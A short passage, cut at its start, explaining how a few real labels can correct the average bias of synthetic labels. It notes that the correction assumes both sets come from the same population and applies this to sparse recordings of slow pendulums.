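where $\hat y$ is a synthetic label and $y$ a real one. If the synthetic labels are too high by 2 on average, the second sum subtracts about 2. The correction works only if the cases with real labels come from the same population as the others. Abdel-Azim and colleagues accordingly recommend this kind of method when the training and target distributions are the same. For slow pendulums, the user would need real recordings of at least a few slow ones, and the correction would be imprecise with so few.
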